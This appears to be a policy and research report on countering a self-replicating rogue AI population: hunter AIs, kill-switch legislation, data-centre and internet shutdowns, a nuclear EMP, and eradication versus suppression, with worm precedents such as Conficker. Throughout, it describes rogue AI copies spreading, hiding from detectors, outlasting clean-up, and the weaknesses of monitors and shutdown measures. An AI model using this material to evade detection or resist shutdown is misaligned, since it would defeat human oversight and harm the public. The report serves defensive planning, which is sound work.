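If a rogue population runs on an open-weight model, defenders who know which one can download it and test thousands of messages on it before using any against real copies. A message that stopped one copy might then stop many others, provided they shared the same model, harness and instructions. The rogue agents could not practise in the same way against a defender's model on a guarded server.

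Sending agents a message that stops them would probably work only once or twice, because they could learn to avoid such tricks, as they can with decoys. A stopped agent's files also stay on the machine, so somebody still has to delete them before something restarts the agent.

### RAND's hunter AI

A more aggressive option is to release an AI that pursues the copies from machine to machine. In the RAND paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) considers this alongside two far more destructive measures, high-altitude nuclear explosions and a global internet shutdown. Vermeer assumes an extreme emergency in which a rogue AI has spread or is about to spread around the world and threatens the survival of the US government or humanity. The paper describes two kinds of "tool AI", meaning narrow models with little or no ability to set their own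 course.

"Digital vermin" would copy themselves onto as many machines as possible and waste the processing power that the rogue AI needs. They would have to break into machines and adapt quickly enough to compete with the rogue AI. Ideally, they would also contain a kill switch to shut them down afterwards, but Vermeer treats this as optional, partly because the rogue AI might find and use it.

Vermin seem a poor choice against anything less than a catastrophe. A rogue population on hijacked machines already takes computing capacity from the owners, and the vermin would use up the rest. They also would not remove the rogue copies, which could resume work as soon as the vermin stopped.

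The second kind, "hunter/killer AI", would find copies and delete them. It would need to break into machines, defeat an adaptable opponent and stay under human control. Vermeer doubts that it could both defeat such an opponent and stay under control, because the restrictions that control it might also make it too weak to win. But hunters could use whole data centres, while the rogue AI might have to gather computing power from hijacked devices. The five biggest owners of AI computing had about 14 million H100-equivalents between them at the end of 2025. One percent of that would be about 14 times the 10,000 in METR's threat model.

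Hunters that copied themselves would also solve the shortage of investigators, because their numbers would grow with the task. Suppose one rogue copy starts a population that doubles every four days. Thirty days later, defenders release one hunter, whose numbers double every two days. After another 30 days there would be about 33,000 of each, and hunters would outnumber rogue copies from then on. This ignores any rogue copies the hunters had already removed, but also any resistance.

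In August 2003, somebody released Welchia, a worm that entered computers, deleted the harmful Blaster worm and installed Microsoft's fix. But it generated so much traffic searching for machines that it disrupted networks, including the US Navy's. A capable AI agent that spread in the same way would be harder to predict than Welchia, which was simple code with a fixed purpose. If the agent's operators lost control of it, it would itself be a rogue AI population.

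Instead of letting hunters spread, defenders could run them in their own data centres and have them work remotely on machines covered by a court order or the owner's consent. These hunters would be slower than self-copying ones, but people could switch them off at any time. Against a population of small, fairly weak copies, a six-month lead might be enough for restricted hunters to win.

Vermeer concludes that tool AI is relatively more likely to work than the other two measures but remains highly speculative. No one has published a test in which an AI hunted down a spreading population of other agents. Such a test would be fairly easy to run on an isolated network like the one the Toronto researchers used, and defenders would learn more from it than from further argument about whether such an AI can be both controllable and effective.

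### How defenders could lose the lead

If somebody stole the weights of a leading model and published them, the lag between rogue AIs and the best models could fall to zero in a day. Most rogue copies would be unable to run such a large model, but the few that could might plan for the rest or find new security flaws for them to use. A rogue population could also begin inside an AI company, with a model that no outside defender had seen. It would be ahead of nearly everyone trying to remove it. Its advantage would shrink as companies trained better models, but months could pass before hosting firms and police forces had anything as good.

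Defenders also can't fully trust their own models. Hunting rogue copies requires an AI with strong hacking skills and access to other people's machines, which would be dangerous if that AI misbehaved. Anthropic's monitors missed half of the simulated attacks in its sabotage tests every time, so they would be a weak safeguard on a hunter. The risk is greatest if the hunters run on the same model as the rogue copies, because whatever made the copies go wrong might also affect the hunters. Using a model from a different company would reduce that risk, though companies train their models in similar ways.

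An older model with a longer record of good behaviour would be the more cautious choice, but a defender using one six months behind the best would lose the 3.2-fold advantage in the table and be roughly evenly matched with a rogue population running the newest open weights.

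## Drastic measures, their costs and what the public would accept

If all narrower measures failed, defenders might turn to ones that harm many people who have nothing to do with the rogue AI. Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji point out in *AI Kill Switches* that broader shutdowns cause more disruption. The table lists six measures, starting with the one that would do the least collateral damage.

| Measure | Who could order it | What it would miss | What it would break |
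|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting off a class of customers | The companies that serve them, and sometimes a government | Copies on hijacked machines | Those customers' work |
| Powering down data centres | The operators, or a court | Copies anywhere else | Every service those sites host |
| Disabling a device model remotely | The manufacturer | Other models, and devices that don't accept updates | Whatever the devices were doing |
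| Disconnecting a country | Its government | Copies already running on either side | Payments, transport and communications there |
| Shutting down the global internet | Nobody alone | Copies that keep running offline | The same things everywhere |
| Nuclear electromagnetic pulse | The leader of a nuclear-armed state | Shielded computers | Power grids, and it could start a nuclear war |

### Customers and data centres

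Defenders could suspend a whole class of customers instead of identifying each copy. Cloud firms could, for example, stop renting GPUs to anyone who had joined in the past month. If 3% of the 10 million customers in the earlier example were that new, the firms would interrupt 300,000 people's work and remove only the copies with recent accounts.

The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill before the US Congress, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company that runs one of the largest AI models to slow or shut it down after a serious incident. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill covers only systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train. If the operator offers the system to others, the bill applies only if the operator earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. A company that defied an emergency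 order could face penalties of up to $20 million a day. In late November the bill was still in committee.

The bill's sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, but it would probably not have applied to that case. It excludes incidents during structured testing and systems that a company doesn't offer to others, and the break-in began in a test of an unreleased model. The bill would also do nothing about copies with their own open weights, because they have no operator to receive the order.

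The British government has rejected a similar power. Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026) quotes the Cabinet Office's argument that blocking models in Britain "would not prevent them being developed or misused elsewhere". This is true, but an order could still remove copies from British data centres. In November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed ten gaps in the country's AI safety framework, including the lack of powers to restrict or halt deployment.

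Colgan and colleagues conclude that American authorities could not cut the electricity to a data centre both quickly and legally. They put this step last of six escalating responses, after monitoring, voluntary disconnection, shutting down the model, shutting down the site and forced disconnection from the network. If a company refused to act, the realistic route would be a court order. The largest US grid operator, PJM, has said that it currently has no authority to curtail power to data centres, according to a Reuters report on Slashdot.

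Even if officials had the authority to cut off grid power, doing so might not stop the computers. Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which backup power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection. The sudden drop in demand can also affect other grid users. ZURB's *the grid just told data centers it might pull the plug* describes how, when a power line failed outside Washington, data centres using 3.1 gigawatts switched to backup power within about 30 seconds, and lights flickered from Virginia to Chicago.

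Having the site's own staff turn off the machines would be much safer than cutting the power. Colgan and colleagues think a power cut would be most useful against a moderately dangerous AI when defenders have located its hardware but nobody can shut down its software. They accept that the cut would probably fail if the AI could set itself up elsewhere before anyone detected it and gave the order.

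### Disabling a device model

A manufacturer can sometimes use an update to disable every device of one model. Samsung did this in the United States in December 2016, when it stopped its Galaxy Note7 phones from charging because their batteries could catch fire. Owners had already returned more than 93% of them. Verizon, a mobile network, initially refused to distribute the update because some customers had no other phone for emergencies.

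A much larger shutdown happened by accident on 19 July 2024, when the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update. It crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and disrupted airlines, hospitals and banks. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but people had to repair many machines by hand, and getting 99% of them working took about ten days. The insurer Parametrix estimated that the largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, lost $5.4 billion.

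The CrowdStrike outage suggests that one company could stop millions of AI copies within hours if they ran on devices the company could update. Disabling television boxes would cause far less harm than disabling hospital computers. However, the unbranded boxes most likely to host copies may have no manufacturer willing to send an update, and a copy that controlled a device might block the update.

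### Disconnecting a country

A government can order internet providers to stop exchanging traffic with the rest of the world. The campaign group Access Now counted 296 internet shutdowns in 54 countries in 2024, though most affected only part of a country. In the United States, a 1934 law lets the president close wire communications facilities during a war or threat of war, but no president has used it to shut down the internet.

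Disconnection would be most useful against a safe haven that exported copies. It wouldn't remove the copies inside, and some could still communicate by satellite. It would also stop outside defenders from working remotely on machines there.

In September 2025 the Taliban cut Afghanistan's internet and phone connections for about 48 hours. Airlines cancelled flights, and UN staff had to use radios and satellite links. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, estimated that Egypt's five-day internet shutdown in 2011 cost at least $90 million. Both economies depended on the internet far less than America's does today.

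In 2016 the consultancy Deloitte estimated that an internet shutdown would cost a highly connected country $23.6 million a day for every 10 million people. At that rate, a week offline would cost the United States about $5.6 billion. This is almost certainly too low, because the CrowdStrike outage cost a few hundred companies roughly that much while most computers were still working.

### Shutting down the whole internet

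Vermeer's paper for RAND is the most detailed public study of the last two measures, and it also covers the hunter AI. Vermeer examines what the United States could do alone and at short notice in an extreme emergency, and considers three ways to shut down the internet.

One drastic measure would be to shut down the internet through its routing system. Networks constantly exchange announcements of which addresses they can reach, and if all the largest backbone providers withdrew theirs at once, nearly the whole internet would become unreachable. But most of these providers are probably outside the United States, and automatic systems might reverse the change. A capable AI might also set up its own routes through smaller networks.

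The second uses the domain name system, which translates names such as example.com into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations run its 13 root servers. Nine are based in the United States and the others in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan, so Vermeer considers this the more tractable option. However, other computers keep copies of the records, so most lookups would keep working for about a day. A rogue AI could also manage without names, which exist mainly for people's convenience.

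The third measure is physical disconnection. There are more than 1,000 exchange points where networks meet and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables. Disabling the 10 to 20 biggest exchanges and important groups of cables could disrupt most traffic. But Vermeer thinks disconnecting everything in time would be physically impossible, because private links and satellites would remain.

Shutting down the internet would not itself remove any copies of a rogue AI. Copies with their own weights could keep running offline, although they couldn't spread to new machines or coordinate. Defenders would have to find and delete them without the internet, which would rule out nearly all the remote methods that make a large clean-up feasible. The shutdown could therefore slow the defenders more than it slowed copies that had already done most of their spreading.

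### A nuclear pulse

A nuclear weapon that explodes high above the ground can produce an electromagnetic pulse, which creates sudden high voltages in wires and electronics below. The aim would be to destroy the computers and power supplies the AI needed.

In the best-known test, Starfish Prime, the United States exploded a 1.4-megaton weapon about 400 kilometres above the Pacific on 9 July 1962. In Hawaii, some 1,450 kilometres away, the pulse put out about 300 streetlights, set off burglar alarms and damaged a telephone link. Radiation from the explosion later damaged several satellites, including Telstar 1, which went into orbit the next day. Most things in Hawaii kept working, but the explosion was far away and the electronics of 1962 were quite different from today's.

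According to Vermeer, a weapon has to explode below an altitude of about 100 kilometres to produce the strongest fields on the ground, and these would cover only around 100,000 square kilometres. Covering the mainland United States would take 50 to 100 explosions. Covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150, with pauses between them for the atmosphere to recover.

Even then, many computers might survive. The strongest pulse could induce 500 volts in a one-centimetre antenna, enough to destroy small components. Inside a windowless building with metal walls, this would fall to 50 volts, and many data centres are similarly well protected. The power grid would be much more vulnerable because of its long lines, so people could lose their electricity while the AI's computers kept running on backup power.

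Other nuclear powers might also mistake the explosions for the start of a nuclear war. Vermeer concludes that a pulse may not be viable, and that cutting power to a particular data centre or region would be better if defenders knew where the AI was. If they didn't, they would have to hit nearly everything, which seems to make sense only against a population that was already likely to kill most people.

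### Deciding without knowing who is attacking

Officials may have to choose among these measures before they know that the attacker is an AI. RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise simulated this situation in four two-hour sessions in 2025. Participants played the president's senior security advisers after a fictional cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. They had to respond without knowing who had launched it. A week later in the scenario, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible and were spreading around the world.

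The choices they preferred depended on whom they suspected:

- If China was responsible, they wanted an assertive response to an act of war, including steps to pre-empt Chinese action around Taiwan.
- If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad international coalition, preferably with China in it.
- If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted China's help at once to lock down networks.

The United States could hardly mobilise against China and seek close cooperation with it at the same time. Waiting for proof would also give the rogue AIs time to multiply, since a population that doubled every four days would more than triple during the scenario's week. Fear of further attacks pushed participants towards more aggressive responses, even very disruptive ones.

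They also looked for measures that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to neutralise dangerous robots and vehicles. But they didn't know which systems to disconnect first, and thought the government was poorly equipped to shut them down. Some suggested building physical switches into the machines, since a compromised machine might ignore a remote command.

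The exercise is better evidence of what officials would want to know than of what they would do. Only 17 of the 50 participants were current or former government officials, and the rest were analysts. The scenario also assumed a far more capable and violent AI than any known today. Still, the conflict between the responses does not depend on those details, and a smaller outbreak could cause the same confusion.

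### When a week offline would be worth it

The economic cost of a week-long worldwide shutdown indicates how harmful a population would have to be to justify it. The world produces about $117 trillion a year, or $2.25 trillion a week. Deloitte's estimates imply that a shutdown would reduce that week's output by up to about 2%, or $45 billion. A more pessimistic guess is 20%, or $450 billion, based on the fall of about a fifth in Britain's output in April 2020, during its first pandemic lockdown. Neither figure counts any deaths that a shutdown might cause.

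Suppose the rogue population has filled all the machines available to it and does harm worth h dollars a day, in proportion to its size. During the shutdown the copies do no harm and don't multiply, while defenders remove all but a share s of them. Afterwards the survivors grow back with a doubling time of T days. By the limited-pool formula, the shutdown prevents the equivalent of

7 + T × log₂(1/s)

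days of harm. It is worthwhile if this number times h is greater than the cost. The table assumes that T is four days.

| Copies that survive | Days of harm prevented | Daily harm needed if the shutdown costs $45 billion | Daily harm needed if it costs $450 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 7 | $6.4 billion | $64 billion |
| 10% | 20 | $2.2 billion | $22 billion |
| 1% | 34 | $1.3 billion | $13 billion |
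| 0.1% | 47 | $1.0 billion | $9.6 billion |

These thresholds are very high. The Asian scams described earlier did at most about $0.3 billion of harm a day, so a rogue population would have to do several times as much harm as that entire industry to reach even the lowest figure in the table. The first row may also be the most realistic, because defenders would find it very hard to remove copies while the internet was down.

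A shutdown is much easier to justify if defenders can use the week to stop the survivors from growing back, for example by fixing the flaw that all the copies use to spread. If the population would otherwise have lasted another year, even the $450 billion shutdown would be worthwhile if the copies were causing about $1.2 billion of harm a day.

The threat of a catastrophe could also justify a shutdown. At $10 million per life, slightly less than American regulators typically use, a $450 billion shutdown would be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of a disaster that killed a million people by 4.5 percentage points. Delaying the disaster would count only if the delay helped somebody prevent it.

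### What people would put up with

*Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Frazier, 2026) cites a September poll in which six in ten American adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI would someday destroy humanity, and half wanted to pause its development. But a pause would take nothing away from most of them in the short term, so the poll is weak evidence about whether they would accept losing their bank cards, work and messages for a week.

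The Covid-19 pandemic is a better guide to how people treat restrictions that affect them directly. When Britain's first lockdown began in March 2020, the pollster YouGov found that 93% of people supported it. Support for a rule doesn't guarantee that people keep following it, though. In a 2021 study of surveys from 14 countries, Petherick and colleagues found that people gradually did less physical distancing, which was hard on them, while more of them wore masks, which was easy. Overall compliance fell only slightly, and it fell less in countries where people trusted each other more.

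A few thousand engineers could shut down the internet for everyone, so a shutdown would not need the public compliance that pandemic measures did. Public opinion would mostly affect how long politicians could keep it going. Removing AI copies from home devices would be more like the pandemic, because millions of owners would each have to do something inconvenient for the benefit of others.

A shutdown would probably be harder to tolerate than a lockdown. People could see that Covid was killing their neighbours, but they might have only the government's word that a rogue AI existed. The internet also made lockdowns bearable, because it let many people work, shop and talk to their families. Without it, public patience might run out within days, especially if payments failed. Participants in two of the RAND sessions discussed how to prevent panic and how people might take action against the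 AI themselves.

### Planning ahead and preventing abuse

Vermeer argues that governments should plan and coordinate before a crisis, because the measures a country can take alone at short notice are risky and unlikely to work. With agreements in place, several countries could respond locally or regionally instead of attempting a global response. In *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, McEachran (2026) stresses that organisations need plans too. If hospitals, banks and power companies could work offline for a week, a shutdown would do less damage, and the amount of harm from rogue AIs needed to justify it would fall in proportion.

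But a shutdown that is cheaper and easier to order is also easier to misuse. Conflicts and protests were the most common triggers for the shutdowns that Access Now counted in 2024, and the governments responsible usually claimed to be protecting public order or security. A rogue AI would be a convenient new excuse, particularly because the public couldn't check whether it existed. The American bill would apply to a "loss-of-control scenario", which *AI 'kill switch' bill floated by US House lawmakers* (Rozen, 2026) describes as a model taking a risky action that its developer did not intend. A government could stretch that definition to cover many ordinary faults.

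A central shutdown system would also be an attractive target for hackers, who could cause an outage meant only for emergencies if they gained control of it. Colgan and colleagues warn that a capable AI might interfere with the computers that carry a shutdown order, or deceive the people who would give it.

The argument about abuse is strongest against permanent powers to disconnect a country. It is much weaker against rehearsals, backup communications and lists of systems that must stay on, because these give officials no new power over anyone. Legislators could require each order for a narrower measure to name the system or site it covers and to expire after a few days unless a court renews it. They could also require a vote in the legislature for a week-long national shutdown, although members would need a way to vote without the internet.

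## Eradication compared with permanent suppression

Defenders who can't remove every copy of a rogue AI might still keep the population small for as long as they keep working at it. For over a century, public health officials have had to choose between eradicating and suppressing infectious diseases, and their experience helps show when it makes sense to attempt eradication.

### What disease control means by eradication

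Dowdle's *The Principles of Disease Elimination and Eradication* describes a scale of possible results that scientists drew up at a 1997 workshop. The last column of the table adds the equivalent of each result for a rogue AI population.

| Result | Meaning | Must the effort continue? | Example | Rogue AI equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Fewer cases, at a level people accept | Yes | Diarrhoeal diseases | A small population, held down by constant work |
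| Elimination | No infections in one area | Yes, to stop them returning | Measles and polio in some regions | No copies in one country |
| Eradication | No infections anywhere, permanently | No | Smallpox | No copies anywhere, and nothing that would restart them |
| Extinction | The germ no longer exists, even in laboratories | No | None | Nobody has the weights or the agent's instructions |

Suppression is the same as control. Smallpox is eradicated but not extinct, because laboratories in the United States and Russia still hold the virus. A rogue population could likewise be eradicated even if its weights remained on many disks, as long as nobody used them to restart it. But anyone can download an open-weight model, whereas only a few people have access to the smallpox samples.

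In 1993 an international task force assessed more than 80 diseases and concluded that only six could be eradicated. Dowdle lists three main conditions for eradication: a practical test that finds every infection able to spread, an effective way to stop the spread, and no reservoir outside humans.

Eradication requires finding the cases, which was easy for smallpox because nearly everyone who could pass it on had a visible rash. Polio is much harder to find because most infected people have no symptoms. The wild virus was still circulating in Afghanistan and Pakistan in 2025, though officials had once expected cases to reach zero by about 2005. A rogue copy that attacks other machines is more like a smallpox patient, while one that pays for its server without drawing attention is more like a polio carrier. No existing detector could find all the copies of the second kind. Eradication also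 requires a test simple enough to use everywhere, and many hosting firms don't keep the records that a detector would need.

Deleting a rogue AI's copy and fixing the flaw that let it in works on a single machine, but doing this everywhere is hard. In *Eradication versus control*, an economic study of disease policy, Barrett points out that eradication succeeds or fails in the place with the worst conditions. For polio, he thought this might be the Nigerian state of Kano. For a rogue AI, it could be a safe haven or a country full of cheap devices that nobody updates. Agents that depend on one company's API are an exception, because that company could cut off their access.

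### Where a removed population could come back from

The condition about reservoirs is the hardest to meet, because deleting a running copy does not remove files stored elsewhere or prevent people from restoring the agents.

| Reservoir | How it restarts the population | How long it lasts | What could remove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backups | An owner restores a machine to its state before the clean-up | Until the backup expires, often weeks or months | Checking backups before restoring them |
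| Dormant machines and drives | Somebody turns on or plugs in a device that was off during the clean-up | Until the device breaks or somebody wipes it, perhaps years | Fixing the machines that it could spread to |
| People who want the agents back | They launch a copy with saved instructions | Until they lose interest or police stop them | Criminal investigations |
| Downloaded weights | They can't start anything alone, but they supply the model | Indefinitely | Nothing realistic, if the model is public |

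Dowdle notes that a reservoir doesn't rule out eradication if defenders have effective tools against it. Backups and dormant machines eventually expire or break, so defenders would mostly just need to keep watching until then. People are a more lasting problem, since new ones can take an interest at any time and the weights will still be there.

Retadup, the worm that French gendarmes removed from about 850,000 computers in 2019, is a recent example of malware returning after a very long gap. Kaspersky's *The Retadup USB worm is back to spread CoffeeLoader* (2026) reports that it now spreads another piece of malware. Antipov (2026), in *850 тысяч компьютеров очистили, ботнет уничтожили*, names Russia as one of the main targets, and РБК's *Новосибирцев предупредили о возрождении побежденного компьютерного вируса* (2026) also reports new infections there. Retadup travels on USB sticks, and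 it may have survived on some that were unplugged during the remote clean-up. Criminals who had kept the code could also have launched it again.

### A population that keeps returning

The formula for a safe haven that exports copies also works for reservoirs. If reservoirs start i new copies a day and defenders remove copies faster than they multiply, the population settles at i/(m − b). If, as before, an unopposed population doubles every four days, b is 0.173, and if defenders remove the average copy after four days, m is 0.25. Reservoirs that start one copy a day then keep about 13 copies running, however large the population was when defenders started.

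With numbers this small, the population will sometimes reach zero by luck and then start again. If returns happen at random, the share of the time with no running copy anywhere is

(1 − b/m)^(i/b)

| How often a reservoir starts a copy | Average number of copies running | Share of the time with none |
|---|---|---|
| Once a day | 13 | 0.1% |
| Once a week | 1.9 | 38% |
| Once a month | 0.4 | 80% |
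| Once a year | 0.04 | 98% |

In the bottom two rows, defenders would usually find nothing even with a perfect detector, and governments would be tempted to stop paying them. If governments did stop, the next return could grow unopposed. The chance of seeing no returns in T days is e^(−iT), so it would take three years without a return to be 95% confident that returns happened less than once a year. Defenders would have to keep looking the whole time, with detectors good enough to notice one copy.

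A small increase in how long copies last would also raise this low level sharply. If the average copy lasted 5.6 days instead of four, m would fall to 0.18 and one return a day would sustain about 143 copies instead of 13. At 5.8 days, the population would start growing without limit.

### When the last copies are worth removing

Removing the last few copies would cost far more per copy than removing the rest. Barrett's economic test asks whether this is still cheaper than paying for suppression for ever. Let S be the yearly cost of suppression, including whatever harm the remaining copies do, and let r be the discount rate, which makes money spent later count for less than money spent now. Suppressing the population for ever then costs the equivalent of S/r today. Eradication is worthwhile if its extra cost, E, is lower:

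E < S/r

Barrett calls the saving a "dividend". Eradicating smallpox took about $100 million in international funding over about ten years and saved the world about $1.35 billion a year by reducing infections and ending the need for vaccination. At a discount rate of 3%, the benefits were about 450 times the cost. Yet the team that led the effort later recalled that it had only narrowly succeeded, so the high return did not make money or political support easy to find.

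At the same discount rate, S/r equals the cost of 33 years of suppression. If suppressing a rogue population cost $100 million a year, it would be worth spending up to $3.3 billion to eradicate it permanently. However, Barrett's test assumes that the disease never comes back. If somebody starts a new rogue population λ times a year on average, defenders save the cost of suppression only until that happens, and the value of eradication falls to S/(r + λ).

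| How often somebody starts a new population | Most that eradication is worth, if suppression costs $100 million a year |
|---|---|
| Never | $3.3 billion |
| Once every 10 years | $770 million |
| Once every 2 years | $190 million |
| Once a year | $97 million |
| Once a month | $8 million |

Eradication therefore makes much more sense for a population running on a stolen leading model that few people have than for one running on public weights. Nobody knows how many people would deliberately launch self-copying agents, but with public weights, one person doing so each year would remove 97% of the dividend. Defenders would also still need some monitoring for other rogue AIs, so eradication would not save that part of S.

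Finding the last copies need not be prohibitively expensive if they are somewhere defenders can search. Repeating the earlier $1.5 million search of flagged customers every month for a year would cost $18 million. Most of the cost would come from searching places the detector doesn't cover, where more money might not be enough to find every copy.

*Optimal Disease Eradication* (Barrett and Hoel, 2007) concludes that if eradication is feasible, the best policy is either to vaccinate few people or to vaccinate enough to eradicate the disease, and never to keep a high vaccination rate permanently. A government already paying for a very high vaccination rate needs only slightly more effort to end the disease and stop paying. This reasoning doesn't apply to a rogue AI population with a lasting reservoir, because slightly more effort would not end it. Very thorough suppression might then be a sensible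 permanent policy, particularly if each copy could do a lot of harm.

Eradication also makes more economic sense early on. Barrett argues that eradicating a new disease may be worthwhile while few people have it but not once it is established, and suggests SARS, a respiratory disease, as a possible example. A rogue AI population would also have fewer reservoirs in its first weeks, because fewer backups would contain it and fewer people would have saved its instructions.

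Countries would still have to agree on who would pay. The end of smallpox saved the United States alone about $150 million a year, so it would have gained even if it had paid for the whole international effort. But Barrett's *Global Disease Eradication* uses game theory to show that a worthwhile eradication can fail because the last country doesn't gain enough from finishing the job. He concludes that eradication generally requires strong international institutions, which don't exist for rogue AI.

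### What happened to Conficker

Conficker, a worm that appeared in November 2008, is the best-measured case of malware that defenders suppressed but never eradicated. It spread through a flaw in Windows that Microsoft had just fixed. Each infected machine tried 250 new web addresses every day. The worm's makers could register any of them to send orders. In early 2009, Microsoft and other organisations formed the Conficker Working Group, which registered or blocked those addresses first. When the makers raised the number to 50,000 a day, the group arranged to block those too.

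This mostly cut the makers off from the botnet, and they later abandoned it, but the machines stayed infected. The Conficker Working Group (2010) described its inability to clean the machines as its biggest failure.

The table combines figures from Dark Reading's *Conficker Dead -- Long Live Conficker*, a SecurityWeek report, detections by the security company Trend Micro, Cluley's *Seven years on, the Conficker worm is not dead… but dominating*, and Bekker's *Report Details Why the Conficker Botnet Was Abandoned* (2019). The 2014 figure comes from the most careful study, *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015).

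| Date | Size | Source |
|---|---|---|
| January 2009 | 9–15 million machines | Estimates at the time |
| April 2010 | Well over 6 million machines | Dark Reading |
| Early 2011 | At least 4 million internet addresses | SecurityWeek |
| 2012 | 2.6 million detections | Trend Micro |
| 2014 | Nearly 1 million machines | Asghari and colleagues |
| Around the start of 2016 | Over 600,000 internet addresses | Cluley |
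| 2019 | Up to 500,000 machines | Bekker |

These sources counted different things, so the table gives only a rough idea of the decline. One machine can appear under several internet addresses, for example. Asghari and colleagues avoided much of this problem by counting addresses hour by hour in 62 countries. They found that infections typically peaked around the end of 2010, almost two years after the response began. Infections seem to have stopped growing because the worm ran out of vulnerable machines.

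After the peak, Conficker infections fell by 37% a year in the median country. At that rate, a million infected machines would take about 30 years to fall to one. The decline may have slowed, because a million infected machines in 2014 should have fallen to about 100,000 by 2019, and Bekker's upper estimate was five times that. The remaining machines were probably the ones their owners looked after least. In many countries, infections fell more slowly than the use of the old Windows versions that the worm could infect.

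Six of the countries had national centres that helped internet providers and their customers clean up infections. Asghari and colleagues found no sign that these countries did better than the others. They suggest that some providers may have ignored Conficker because it no longer seemed dangerous. CIO's *Cleaning up botnets takes years, if ever, to complete* reports Asghari's view that the remaining users might stay infected for ever.

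Conficker is good evidence that removal can take decades when nobody is determined to finish it. It is weaker evidence that a determined effort would fail, because the harm had largely stopped and governments had little reason to pay to clean the last million machines. Suppressing a rogue AI would be harder in one respect. Blocking the addresses Conficker used to get instructions made millions of infected machines nearly harmless, but a rogue AI copy would keep acting without instructions until somebody removed it.

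### Would a widespread population be permanent?

Mittelsteadt and colleagues write in their March 2026 report that steady pressure from the authorities could keep rogue agents at a stable low level, much as police do with cybercriminals. The agents would become "roaches of the internet", occasionally overrunning unprotected computers but unable to expand much further.

They describe two developments that could upset this balance: protection by a state or a local strongman, and a new way for AI systems to keep learning after training. If rogue agents could learn efficiently from experience, they might gain resources, improve, and use their new abilities to gain still more. AI companies could use the same method with far more computing power, so defenders might keep up. But the companies might be slower to use it, because they would want to check that it was safe first.

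The same report argues that permanently shutting down agents with hidden data centres and hijacked machines around the world would be extraordinarily difficult, and that surviving clusters could rebuild the rest. METR's 2024 argument about hidden clusters supports this view, as does the forecast by Zhou and Freeman at Anthropic that a population on household devices would be hard to shut down.

Much of the historical evidence for permanence is about people, though. Mittelsteadt and colleagues mention that online drug markets reappeared within months after police closed Silk Road, but sellers and buyers rebuilt them because they wanted to trade. Long survival doesn't prove permanence either. Sality, a botnet whose machines contacted each other instead of a central server, was active for 23 years. Arghire (2026), in *23-Year-Old Sality P2P Botnet Disrupted*, reports that an international operation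 took it down this year by manipulating the lists infected machines used to find each other.

Other people doubt that a rogue population could last long enough to need removing. Mittelsteadt and colleagues accept that even the "roaches" might be implausible if spare computing power is scarce or other agents outcompete the rogue ones. An agent that began by spreading might drift to other goals, or its maker might regain control of it. Some past malware, including WannaCry and the Mozi botnet, contained a kill switch that stopped it. A population that doesn't upgrade its models will keep falling further behind the defenders.

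The doubters are probably right about today's agents, which have not shown that they can earn enough to keep themselves running. Their argument is weaker for copies that run on hijacked machines, because they don't have to rent servers. It also depends on agents' current abilities, which are changing quickly. Mittelsteadt and colleagues warn that agents could become hard to shut down soon after the first ones can sustain themselves. Even a population that could be removed might be permanent in practice if, like Conficker, it never did enough harm for anyone to pay for the final clean-up.

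### Number, spread and variety

The number of copies mainly affects how long eradication takes, unless the population has passed the tipping point at which investigators can't keep up. With the rates used above and no returns, 1,000 copies would take about 90 days to fall to one, and a million would take about 180 days.

In 1988 the Morris worm infected about 10% of the computers on the internet, a far larger share than any rogue AI is likely to reach soon. But this was only a few thousand machines, most of them at universities and research sites whose own administrators cleared the worm within days.

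A rogue AI population is much more likely to be permanent if it is spread across many countries, because copies can survive wherever R stays above 1. Suppose the authorities in each country have a 95% chance of bringing R below 1. If copies are running in 20 countries, the chance that all 20 succeed is 36%, and for 100 countries it is 0.6%. This assumes that each country succeeds or fails independently. Shared tools and warrants prepared in advance would improve these odds by helping many countries at once. Even so, ten copies in each of 100 countries could be much harder to eradicate than 100,000 copies at one cooperative hosting firm.

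Variety protects a population from measures, such as planted messages, that exploit a weakness all the copies share. Suppose defenders have a 50% chance of finding such a weakness in any given model. They would then have a 50% chance of stopping a population that used one model, but only a 3% chance of stopping all of a population that used five.

A reader of *Personality self-replicators*, an essay about agents made of small text files, argued online that coordinated shutdown would become very hard once such agents were diverse enough. The essay's writer agreed, but replied that the ability to mutate doesn't guarantee success and that many evolutionary lineages die out. Variety also has drawbacks for the agents, since instructions that work well with one model may fail with another. And it gives them little protection if every model belongs to a company that refuses them service.

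### Signs that suppression is failing

Defenders could tell that suppression is weakening before the number of copies rises by tracing where new copies come from. In the example with 13 copies, reservoirs start one copy a day and the running copies make about 2.2 more, so 31% of new copies come from reservoirs. While the population is steady, this share equals 1 − R. Epidemiologists use the same method for measles in countries where many cases come from abroad. If the share fell from 31% to 4%, R would have risen from 0.69 to 0.96, and the population would be close to growing by itself.

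Defenders should also record how long each copy had been running when they removed it. If the average rose from four days towards 5.8, suppression would be close to failing even if they were removing more copies than ever. A few copies that had survived for months would suggest that part of the population was running somewhere defenders rarely looked.

If investigators caught fewer copies, the population could be shrinking or the copies could have become better at hiding. Decoys and victims' reports would help distinguish the two. If decoys recorded as many attacks as before while investigators caught half as many copies, the investigators would probably be missing more copies.

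Finally, the danger could grow unnoticed while the number of copies stayed steady, if the copies were switching to better models. Thirteen copies of a weak model might do little more than waste electricity, but thirteen copies of a much stronger one could find new software flaws or steal enough money to expand. Defenders would need to test what captured copies could do and reconsider whether a previously acceptable level of suppression was still enough.
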